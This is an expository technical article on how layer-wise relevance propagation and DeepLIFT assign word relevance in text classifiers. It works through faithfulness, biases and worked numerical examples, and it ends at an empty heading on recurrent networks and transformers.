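# Word relevance in text classifiers: how well layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT explain correct and incorrect predictions

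## Word relevance and what it means for it to be faithful

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It might sort newsgroup posts by topic or film reviews by how favourable they are. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and are often accurate, but their output doesn't include a reason for any particular answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are two methods that try to explain an answer after the network has produced it. Each takes a trained network and a single text, works backwards from the network's output to its input, and gives every word a number for how much it contributed to the answer. LRP dates from 2015 and was first used on image classifiers. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, followed soon after.

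Researchers have since developed other kinds of explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls word scores "highlight explanations" and discusses them alongside prose explanations written by a language model and the step-by-step reasoning it produces before an answer. Word scores have the practical advantage that anyone with access to an existing classifier can usually compute them without changing or retraining it. Sun lists exposing errors among the main uses of explanations of any kind, and this use is the most problematic one here.

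### From words to class scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so each word must first become a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, applied LRP to a classifier of newsgroup posts. They used embeddings of 300 numbers each from word2vec, a method that learns them from unlabelled text. The variant they chose learns by predicting a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. This lets the network use words that are missing from its training posts, such as "weightlessness", whose embedding captures enough of its meaning for the network to treat it as evidence of a post about space.

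The network's input is a table of the text's word embeddings, with one column per word. For a 400-word post, the length at which Arras and colleagues cut off their texts, the table holds 120,000 numbers.

The network's layers condense the table into a few hundred features, each of which responds to some pattern in a short run of words. The last layer then computes one number per class, the class score (also known as the logit). For class $k$ it is a weighted sum:

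$$s_k = \sum_j x_j\, w_{jk} + b_k$$

Here $x_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in this text, $w_{jk}$ is the weight that training has given that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant, the bias. Class scores can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{k'}}}$$

The class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and that class is the prediction.

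Score and probability behave differently, though. Suppose a classifier gives a post a score of 4 for space, 3 for medicine and 0 for graphics. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 per cent. If added medical words raise the medicine score to 5 and leave the other scores unchanged, the probability of space drops to 27 per cent, although the evidence for space is the same as before. The probability of a class always depends on the evidence about all the classes. Arras and colleagues instead break down the class score, which concerns only that class, into contributions from individual words.

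### A signed number for each word

The relevance of a word is its share of a class score. Positive relevance means the word counts for the class, negative relevance means it counts against the class, and relevance near zero means it contributed little. The target class is the class whose score is being explained. Whoever runs the method chooses it, and the choice matters because the same word can count for one class and against another. Arras and colleagues explained a post from the space newsgroup twice, once with space as the target class and once with medicine. When a prediction is correct, the obvious target is the predicted class, which is also the true class, but when a prediction is wrong, the target could be either the predicted class or the true one.

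LRP and DeepLIFT first assign a relevance to every single number in the input table. A word's relevance is then the sum over its column:

$$R_t = \sum_i R_{i,t}$$

where $t$ is the word's position in the text and $i$ runs over the numbers in its embedding. LRP's rules hand the class score down from layer to layer in a way that keeps the total constant, so the word relevances add up to the class score, apart from small losses on the way. This property is conservation. With DeepLIFT the relevances add up to a difference: the class score for the text minus the class score for a reference input that stands for "no information", commonly a table of zeros.

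If the space score of 4 breaks down into 3 for "orbit", 2 for "launch", −1 for "patient" and 0 for every other word, each number is that word's contribution to the score. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) call the text fragments that count most for a class "evidence" and those that count most against it "counter-evidence". In this example, "orbit" and "launch" are evidence and "patient" is counter-evidence.

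### Why the gradient is a different quantity

Sensitivity analysis, an older way to score words, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score would change if one input number changed by a tiny amount. It squares this rate and treats the result as the input's importance. The method takes little compute and is available in every neural network library, but it measures how sensitive the score is to an input rather than how much that input contributed to the score.

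Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with money. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so a spare dollar is better invested in $x_2$. But if the investor has already put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and $x_2$ for 10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient ranks the investments by their return on the next dollar, while the second ranking is based on how much each contributed to the final amount.

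In a linear classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the inputs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the relevance of input $p$ as $x_p w_p$, its value times its weight, and its sensitivity as $w_p^2$, which depends only on the weight. Suppose the inputs are word counts and "orbit" has a large weight for the class "space". Its sensitivity is then large in every text, even a cake recipe that never mentions it, but its relevance in that recipe is zero. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains, using images, that sensitivity shows what would make an image more or less a car, while relevance shows what makes it a car.

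Sensitivity has two further drawbacks for text. Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so sensitivity cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Also, a tiny change to an embedding usually produces a vector that belongs to no word, so the gradient describes a change that no writer could make. Multiplying the gradient by the input, without squaring, restores the sign and makes the score depend on what is present in the text. Ancona and colleagues prove that, in a purely linear model, this gives the same result as LRP and as DeepLIFT with a reference input of zero. In deeper networks the methods can disagree.

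### Faithful, plausible, class-discriminative

Relevance methods can disagree, so we need a standard for what makes a set of relevances good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two standards that earlier work often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Sun (2026) uses the same definitions and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do a task.

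Linear classifiers show how far the two standards can diverge, because their relevances are the terms of the sum, with the bias spread over them, so their faithfulness is not in doubt. Alongside their network, Arras and colleagues trained a linear classifier on word frequencies. Among the words with the highest relevance for the space newsgroup were "henry" and "nicho". No reader would give "henry" as a reason for filing a post under space, but 79.1 per cent of its 201 occurrences in the training posts came from that newsgroup, and "nicho" appeared in nine training posts, all of them from there. The classifier did rely on these names, and it was nearly as accurate as the best network, classifying 80.1 per cent of the test posts correctly against the network's 80.2 per cent.

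Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite failure with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do well because they would soon learn to distrust any answer with highlighted punctuation, and the highlights would look convincing on every correct prediction. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. The example is extreme, but with ordinary methods too, any link between how convincing the highlights look and whether the classifier is right will improve people's performance, whether or not the highlights are faithful.

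Inspecting several explanations also doesn't show which one to believe. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to one sentence about a film, using a classifier built on the language model BERT. The word "eastwood" ranked as the most important word under one method, the least important under two others, and somewhere in the middle under the fourth. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated actors' names with good or bad reviews could not have used these rankings to tell whether it did.

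Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also use the term "class-discriminative", which comes from work on image classifiers. A method is class-discriminative if its evidence for a class relates to that class and distinguishes it from the others. This property is also separate from faithfulness. Suppose a classifier assigns a scientific abstract to computer science largely because of the word "system". A method that reports "system" is faithful, but someone who sees only that word could as easily guess physics.

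Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check, because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, which is why Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, not faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with the right answers. Incorrect predictions need explaining too, and a test that depends on the right answer tends to measure what the model should have done.

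They also propose that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. Every method of this kind is an approximation, because a single number per word cannot fully represent the combined effect of two words. Ancona and colleagues derive this limit for all the methods they compare, including LRP and DeepLIFT. A method might be faithful enough on texts that the classifier gets right and less faithful on texts that it gets wrong, or the reverse, and only a test that separates the two groups would reveal the difference.

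### One wrong prediction

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, studied a network that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network mistakenly put "it never fails to engage us", which is praise, on the negative side. When they ran LRP with the predicted class as the target, "fails" stood out, and as far as the relevances showed, the network had not taken "never" into account.

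If the network classified the sentence as negative because it gave "fails" a lot of weight and "never" almost none, a faithful explanation has to highlight "fails". This looks wrong to someone who reads English, because the two words belong together and "never fails" makes the sentence favourable. But the explanation is supposed to account for the negative prediction, which no sensible reading of the sentence supports. Highlights that treated "never fails" as praise would match the reader's understanding but misrepresent how the network made its prediction.

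"Fails" could still pass as class-discriminative, because a person who saw only that word would probably guess a negative review, as the network did. People may therefore judge the highlight right if the experimenter shows them only the word, but wrong if they see the whole sentence.

Arras and colleagues tried shorter variants. The network rated "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, so it could use "never" as a negation. They conjecture that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the negation. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests largely on the LRP scores, whose faithfulness is in doubt. LRP might have misjudged a joint effect of "never" and "fails" that one number per word cannot express. Odd-looking relevances can come from a bad method or a bad classifier, as Arras and colleagues point out, and when a text is misclassified, the reader already knows that the classifier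 has gone wrong somewhere.

Tests that delete words in order of relevance and studies that show the relevant words to human readers lead to different conclusions about explanations of wrong predictions. The question is which method, if either, shows whether LRP and DeepLIFT reflect what the classifier did when it made the mistake.

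## Calculating word relevance in a convolutional classifier

LRP and DeepLIFT work backwards through a network's layers, so the calculation depends on what those layers do. The newsgroup classifier whose predictions Arras and colleagues explained is a convolutional network, one of the simplest designs that can respond to short phrases as well as single words. It computes class scores from word embeddings in only a few operations, so a reader can work out every relevance by hand for a small enough text.

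### From embeddings to a prediction

A convolutional network reads a text through filters. A filter is a small table of weights that covers a few neighbouring words, and the network slides it along the text one word at a time. At each position the network multiplies every embedding number under the filter by the matching weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the filter's bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one alone. For filter $j$ at position $t$:

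$$x_{j,t} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i,\tau} x_{i,t+\tau}\, w_{i,j,\tau} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the numbers in an embedding and $\tau$ over the words under the filter. A large value means that the words at that position match the pattern the filter learned in training.

The next step, max-pooling, keeps only the highest value that each filter reached anywhere in the text:

$$x_j = \max_t\, x_{j,t}$$

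The last layer computes the class scores $s_k$ from these features. Max-pooling discards information about where and how often a pattern occurred, so a post that mentions "orbit" once can have the same features as a post that mentions it ten times.

The networks in this research are small by current standards. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), the first paper to use LRP on text, used 800 filters, each covering two words. With 300 numbers per word, each filter has 600 weights. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), in which people repaired text classifiers by switching off bad features, used only 30 filters, with ten covering two words, ten covering three and ten covering four. Training adjusted 27,030 numbers in these filters and, for a two-class task, another 62 in the last layer.

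An invented example can be much smaller still. Take the misclassified film review "it never fails to engage us", cut it down to three words, and give each word an embedding of two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| fails | 2 | 0 |
| engage | 0 | 1.5 |

The network has two filters, each one word wide. The first reads only the first number and the second reads only the second number, both with a weight of 1 and no bias. The first number could stand for how harsh a word is and the second for how warm it is. ReLU changes nothing, because no value is negative. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the two features after max-pooling. The first filter reaches its maximum on "fails", so $h_1 = 2$, and the second reaches its maximum on "engage", so $h_2 = 1.5$. The last layer computes two class scores:

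$$s_{\text{neg}} = 2h_1 - h_2 = 2.5 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{pos}} = -h_1 + 2h_2 = 1$$

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 82 per cent for negative and 18 per cent for positive. The text is praise, so the prediction is wrong. The error occurs because each filter covers only one word, so the network cannot treat "never fails" as a unit. Another word also produces a higher value than "never" under both filters, so removing "never" from the text would change neither score.

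### LRP, one layer at a time

LRP starts at the output, where it sets the relevance of the target class to that class's score and the relevance of every other class to zero. With the negative class as the target, the starting relevance is 2.5.

The last layer is linear, and for linear layers the usual choice on text is the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j \qquad\text{with}\quad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} \quad\text{and}\quad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

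Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$ in the forward pass, and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$. The rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of its shares from those units. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

In the example, the two features contributed $2 \times 2 = 4$ and $-1 \times 1.5 = -1.5$ to the negative score, for a total of 2.5. Leaving out $\varepsilon$ for now, the first feature's share is $4/2.5 = 1.6$ and the second's is $-1.5/2.5 = -0.6$. Multiplying these shares by the relevance of 2.5 gives $+4$ and $-1.5$. A share can therefore exceed one or be negative, but the shares still add up to one.

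At max-pooling, all of a feature's relevance goes to the position that won:

$$R_{j,t} = \begin{cases} R_j & \text{if position } t \text{ had the highest value of } x_{j,t} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The relevance of $+4$ goes to the first filter's position on "fails", the $-1.5$ goes to the second filter's position on "engage", and every other position gets zero. Gradients follow the same route during training. Relevance passes through ReLU unchanged.

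The filters are linear as well, so the epsilon rule applies again, this time within the winning position. The embedding of "fails" is $(2, 0)$ and the first filter reads only its first number, which therefore receives the whole $+4$. In the same way the second number of "engage" receives the whole $-1.5$. The last step adds up each word's embedding numbers:

| Word | Relevance of first number | Relevance of second number | Word relevance |
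|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fails | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| engage | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The word relevances add up to 2.5, the score for the negative class. "Fails" is evidence for that class and "engage" is evidence against it. The zero for "never" accurately reflects how this network computes the score.

When a filter covers more than one word, the epsilon rule also divides relevance between the words. Suppose that a two-word filter is applied to "never fails", where "never" contributes $-1$ and "fails" contributes $+3$. The filter's value is then 2. If its feature has a relevance of 4, "never" gets $-1/2 \times 4 = -2$ and "fails" gets $3/2 \times 4 = 6$. The negative relevance of "never" shows that it weakens the effect of "fails" in this filter.

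Max-pooling makes the result sparse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that only the stretches of text that max-pooling selected have non-zero relevance for a feature. Their 30 filters can select at most 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 words from a text of 150, and usually select fewer because the stretches often overlap. Repeated words can also receive different relevance. If "fails" occurred twice in the example, both occurrences would tie for the maximum, and a program that takes the first one would give it $+4$ and the second one nothing.

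A word's relevance also differs from the effect of deleting it. Deleting "fails" from the example makes "never" the winner under the first filter, with a value of 0.5. The negative score then falls by 3, from 2.5 to $-0.5$, although the relevance of "fails" was 4. Likewise, deleting "engage" raises the score by 1, not by 1.5. The relevances divide up the score that the network computed with "fails" as the winner, so they don't reflect which word would have come second.

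LRP has other rules for linear layers, and Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, describe a family of them that differ in how they treat the weights. One rule, popular for images, counts only positive weights and so produces only positive relevance. In the example it would give "fails" $+2.5$ and "engage" nothing, which still adds up to the score but hides that "engage" lowered it. Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$ works well for convolutional networks on text, where it has the advantage of keeping the sign. The sign is especially useful for a misclassified text, because readers also want to see which words counted against the wrong answer.

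### Conservation, and what the biases absorb

In the example, each layer passed on exactly as much relevance as it received. The relevance of the two features added up to 2.5, the class score, and so did the relevance of the filter positions and of the embedding numbers.

In their LSTM chapter, Arras and colleagues compare the conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Because relevance is conserved, it can be read in points of class score, so a relevance of $+4$ is four points. In practice, the constant $\varepsilon$ and the biases can absorb some of the relevance.

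The first leak is usually minor. With the formula above and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the value used in the first LRP experiments on text, "fails" gets 3.96 instead of 4 and "engage" gets $-1.48$ instead of $-1.5$, so the total is 2.48 instead of 2.5. The loss grows when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives $+3$ and $-2.95$, the total is 0.05 and the denominator is 0.06, so a sixth of the unit's relevance is lost. A large $\varepsilon$ keeps only the strongest factors in the explanation. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-7}$, which makes the leak negligible.

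Biases are a bigger problem because a bias contributes to the score but doesn't come from any word. Suppose the negative score in the example had a bias of 0.5, which would raise it to 3. There are two common ways to deal with the extra 0.5.

One option is to treat the bias as an additional input with a constant value of 1. It receives its share of relevance, but nothing lies below it in the network, so the relevance stays there. The words keep their relevances of $+4$ and $-1.5$, which add up to 2.5, and the bias holds the remaining 0.5. Arras and colleagues handled biases this way in their comparison of explanations for recurrent networks.

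The alternative is to divide the bias equally among the unit's inputs and count each part as that input's own contribution. Arras and colleagues did so in their first newsgroup experiments, and they divided the stabilising constant in the same way:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} + \dfrac{b_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}{n}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

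Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the relevance that input $i$ receives from unit $j$. No relevance is lost with this formula. In the example with the added bias, "fails" gets $+4.25$ and "engage" gets $-1.25$ (again ignoring $\varepsilon$), which add up to exactly 3.

Sharing out the biases makes the total exact, but a bias is the same for every text, so the quarter point added to each word reflects nothing about "fails" or "engage". In a two-word filter, each word receives half of the filter's bias even if its own embedding contributed nothing, and a feature with a value of zero still receives a small part of the output bias. Keeping the bias separate seems more transparent, because the remainder shows how much of the score the words don't account for. With either approach, a total that matches the score is little evidence that the individual numbers are right,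 since dividing the score equally among all the words would also satisfy conservation without explaining the prediction.

### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

DeepLIFT avoids the question of who should own the bias by explaining a difference. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network twice, once on the actual input and once on a reference input, and record the value of every unit both times. Writing a bar over the reference values, the difference for a unit $x$ is $\Delta x = x - \bar{x}$. The method then shares out the difference in the class score so that the relevances satisfy

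$$\sum_i R_i = \Delta s = s - \bar{s}$$

which they call summation-to-delta. It is DeepLIFT's counterpart to conservation. The choice of reference matters a great deal, but an input of all zeros makes the arithmetic easy.

The calculation runs on multipliers. The multiplier $m_{ij}$ between an input $i$ and a unit $j$ is the input's contribution to $\Delta x_j$ divided by $\Delta x_i$. It resembles a gradient, except that it describes the whole step from the reference to the actual value, where a gradient describes an infinitely small step. Multipliers combine across layers the way gradients do:

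$$m_{ik} = \sum_j m_{ij}\, m_{jk}$$

A program can therefore start at the class score and work back to the embeddings in one pass. The relevance of each number in an embedding is then its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

For a linear layer the multiplier is just the weight. The bias is present in both runs, so it cancels when one subtracts the reference value, and DeepLIFT never gives a bias any relevance. For a nonlinear unit $y = f(z)$ with a single input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two differences:

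$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

When $z$ is very close to its reference value, the ratio approaches the ordinary derivative, and the program uses the derivative instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

Max-pooling also needs a rule. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT that assigns the whole difference to the winning position, the one with the highest filter value, as LRP does with relevance. With a reference of all zeros, a filter has the same reference value at every position, so the difference at the winning position equals the feature's difference, and the multiplier is 1. If the reference is a text with real words, the filter's values vary from position to position and the rule is harder to justify. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to treat maxima as an open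 question.

With the reference at zero, every unit in the three-word example has a reference value of zero, including both class scores. The multipliers for the negative score are $2$ and $-1$ in the last layer and $1$ at every step below it along the winning path. The first number of "fails" differs from the reference by 2, so its relevance is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The second number of "engage" differs by 1.5, so its relevance is $-1 \times 1.5 = -1.5$. "Never" is not on a winning path, so its relevance is zero. LRP gave the same relevances, and they add up to the difference between the negative score and its reference value, $2.5 - 0$.

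Adding the bias of 0.5 to the negative score would not change them. The text would score 3 and the reference 0.5, so the difference to explain would still be 2.5.

DeepLIFT explains the class score instead of the probability for a different reason. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a class score of $x_1 + x_2$. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function used in place of softmax when there are two classes, converts this score to an output between 0 and 1. In the reference, both inputs are 0 and the output is 0.5. If $x_1$ is 100 and $x_2$ is 0, the output is almost exactly 1 and $x_1$ gets the whole difference of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, and each gets 0.25. The relevance of $x_1$ has halved because $x_2$ now supports the same class, although $x_1$ contributes 100 to the class score in both cases.

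### Where the two methods part

The three-word example has no biases in its filters. A trained network does, and a negative bias works as a threshold, because the words must match the filter's pattern strongly enough to overcome it before the filter responds at all. The simplest case is a unit with one input and a bias of $-1$:

$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

At $x = 3$ the output is 2. In LRP with the bias kept separate, the input contributes 3 and the bias $-1$, so the input gets a relevance of $3/2 \times 2 = 3$ and the bias gets $-1$. In DeepLIFT with a reference of zero, the sum inside the ReLU rises from $-1$ to 2, a difference of 3, while the output rises from 0 to 2. The Rescale multiplier is therefore $2/3$, and the input gets $2/3 \times 3 = 2$.

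| Input $x$ | Output | LRP, input | LRP, bias | DeepLIFT, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Both sets of numbers add up as intended, but anyone who looks only at the words sees only the input's number. Near the threshold, as $x$ goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the output and DeepLIFT's relevance barely change, while LRP's relevance jumps from 0 to 1.1. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same kind of unit, with a bias of $-10$, to criticise the product of gradient and input, which behaves exactly like LRP in this case.

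The effect can change which word ranks highest. Suppose one word has $x = 3$ at this unit, another has $x = 2.5$ at a unit without a bias, and both units add directly to the class score. LRP ranks the first word higher, at 3 against 2.5, but DeepLIFT ranks the second higher, at 2.5 against 2. A person who highlighted only the most relevant word would therefore highlight a different word with each method, although the network and the text are the same.

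If LRP divided the bias among the inputs, it would also give 2 here, but only because the unit's single input receives the whole bias. With a second input whose value is zero, that version of LRP gives 2.5 to the first input and $-0.5$ to the second, while DeepLIFT gives 2 and 0.

A silent ReLU can also carry information, and here LRP misses it entirely. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that amounts to

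$$y = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

When both inputs are 0, the output is 0, and when both are 1, the output is 1. Either input alone would bring the output to 1, so it's natural to split the credit, and DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5. In LRP, the ReLU receives no relevance because its value is zero. All the relevance goes to the bias of 1, and both inputs get zero. The gradient is also zero, and deleting one input at a time would show no effect because the other input keeps the output at 1.

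How much these cases matter in a real text classifier depends on its biases, and the published tests of the two effects come from other fields. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect short patterns inserted into artificial DNA sequences. The product of gradient and input jumped once a match passed a certain strength and then barely distinguished strong matches from very strong ones, so weak matches could look too important. But on images of handwritten digits, the product did about as well as a method designed to avoid both the threshold and the silent-unit problem, so they concluded that such cases were probably uncommon there.

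### When contributions cancel inside a unit

The Rescale rule multiplies everything that enters a unit by the same factor. This is misleading when positive and negative contributions cancel each other. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

A feature like this is high only if both inputs are high, much like a logical "and". Suppose $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a reference of zero. The ReLU receives $+5$ from the first input and $-3$ from the second, so its value is 2. Its multiplier under the Rescale rule is 1, so the first input gets $5 - 5 = 0$ and the second gets $+3$. The smaller input gets all the credit, although the output would be zero without the larger one. LRP and the product of gradient and input assign the same scores.

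DeepLIFT's second rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel, treats the positive and the negative contributions separately. Write $\Delta z^+$ for the sum of the positive contributions to the unit and $\Delta z^-$ for the sum of the negative ones. The rule measures how much the positive part changes the output when it arrives first and how much when it arrives after the negative part, and takes the average:

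$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\bar z + \Delta z^+) - f(\bar z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\bar z + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(\bar z + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

The formula for $\Delta y^-$ is the same with the two signs exchanged. In the example, the positive part raises the ReLU's output by 5 if it is added first. If it is added second, it raises the output by only 2, because 3 of its 5 units cancel the negative part. The average is $\Delta y^+ = 3.5$. The negative part changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the output by 3 if it is added second, so $\Delta y^- = -1.5$. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_1$, the first input gets $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ and the second gets $+1.5$, so the credit is now equal and still adds up to 3.

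The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it, is based on averaging over the order in which they arrive. RevealCancel applies this rule to only two players per unit, the positive and negative parts, so it needs little computation.

For text, the choice of rule matters most when a filter covers several words that work against each other, as "never" and "fails" might. It makes no difference in the three-word example, where each filter reads a single number and nothing can cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues found that RevealCancel worked better than Rescale on the digit images, where the task was to choose up to 157 pixels to erase so that the network would mistake one digit for another. On the DNA sequences, the best combination was Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the layer after them. They suggest that an inactive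 convolutional unit may have received only noise, to which RevealCancel can assign relevance while Rescale assigns none. They did not test text classifiers, so it remains unclear which rule is better for text, and anyone who reports DeepLIFT relevances should state which rule produced them.

### When LRP equals gradient times input

The product of gradient and input for a word is found by multiplying each number in its embedding by the gradient of the class score with respect to that number, then adding the results. In the three-word example, the gradient of the negative score at "fails" is $(2, 0)$ and the embedding is $(2, 0)$, which gives $+4$. At "engage" the gradient is $(0, -1)$ and the embedding is $(0, 1.5)$, which gives $-1.5$. "Never" has a gradient of zero, so its product is zero. It is not a coincidence that these values equal the LRP relevances.

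The reason lies in how the epsilon rule treats ReLU. Suppose that at some layer the relevance of each unit $j$ already equals its value times its gradient, $R_j = x_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to $x_j$. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the gradient is 1. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the epsilon rule gives the layer below

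$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, x_j g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{x_j}{z_j}\, g_j$$

The ratio $x_j / z_j$ is the unit's output divided by its input. An active ReLU outputs its input, so the ratio is 1, and an inactive one outputs zero, so the ratio is 0. In both cases the ratio equals the ReLU's gradient. The sum is therefore the chain rule for the gradient $g_i$, which gives $R_i = x_i g_i$. The same argument applies at each earlier layer, down to the embeddings.

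Shrikumar and colleagues gave a proof of this in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues derived the equality as a special case of a more general result. It holds exactly under these conditions:

- The constant $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore.
- Each bias counts in the denominator $z_j$ and keeps its own share of relevance, so that none of it goes to the words.
- Every nonlinear unit between the embeddings and the class score is a ReLU. Max-pooling is allowed, because LRP and the gradient both follow the winner.
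- Relevance starts from the class score, before softmax.
- The network never multiplies one unit's value by another's, as the gates of recurrent networks and the attention of transformers do.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) gives the conditions on $\varepsilon$, ReLU and the class score in nearly the same form. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for ReLU networks by comparing how each method divides the joint effects of several inputs.

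Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result that covers other nonlinear units. They show that LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule both calculate gradients with the chain rule, but replace the slope $f'(z)$ of each nonlinear unit. LRP uses $f(z)/z$ instead, and DeepLIFT uses the Rescale ratio. The table applies all three to single units, with the reference at zero. The other two functions, tanh and the sigmoid, are smooth. Tanh runs from $-1$ to 1 and passes through the origin, while the sigmoid runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

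| Method | Factor at the unit | ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, output 2 | tanh(x) at x = 3, output 0.995 | sigmoid(x) at x = 0.01, output 0.5025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $f'(z)$ | 3 | 0.03 | 0.0025 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $f(z)/z$ | 3 | 0.995 | 0.5025 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $\dfrac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$ | 2 | 0.995 | 0.0025 |

For tanh, LRP agrees with DeepLIFT, but the gradient fails to reflect the input's effect. The curve is almost flat at 3, so the gradient is close to zero even though the input has pushed the output nearly to its maximum. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference agree whenever the network has no biases and all its nonlinear units output zero for an input of zero, as tanh and ReLU do. The three-word example meets both conditions, so every method gave the same result there.

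LRP doesn't work properly with sigmoid units, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 even when its input is 0. For an input of 0.01, the output is 0.5025, and LRP attributes all of it to that input. The problem gets worse with more inputs. If two inputs of 1 and $-0.99$ add up to the same 0.01, LRP gives them relevances of about $+50$ and $-50$. In experiments on digit images, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's relevances for networks with sigmoid units were concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful. LRP is therefore a poor choice for a classifier with sigmoid units unless someone adapts its rules to them.

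Both methods are also easy to program. Every neural network library can already compute gradients, and Ancona and colleagues show that a few lines of code can turn this computation into LRP or DeepLIFT by replacing the slope of each nonlinear unit. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per text and target class, and DeepLIFT needs an additional forward pass for the reference. Measuring the effect of deleting each word in turn would take 400 extra forward passes for a 400-word post.

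Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared gradient. Because their newsgroup network uses only ReLU units, multiplying the gradient by the input would have given the same word relevances as LRP, apart from the effects of $\varepsilon$ and of dividing the biases among the inputs. If LRP beats sensitivity analysis on such a network, the likely reason is that signed contributions are more informative than squared slopes, and a single call to an ordinary gradient routine would have provided most of the benefit.

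## Rules for recurrent networks and transformers

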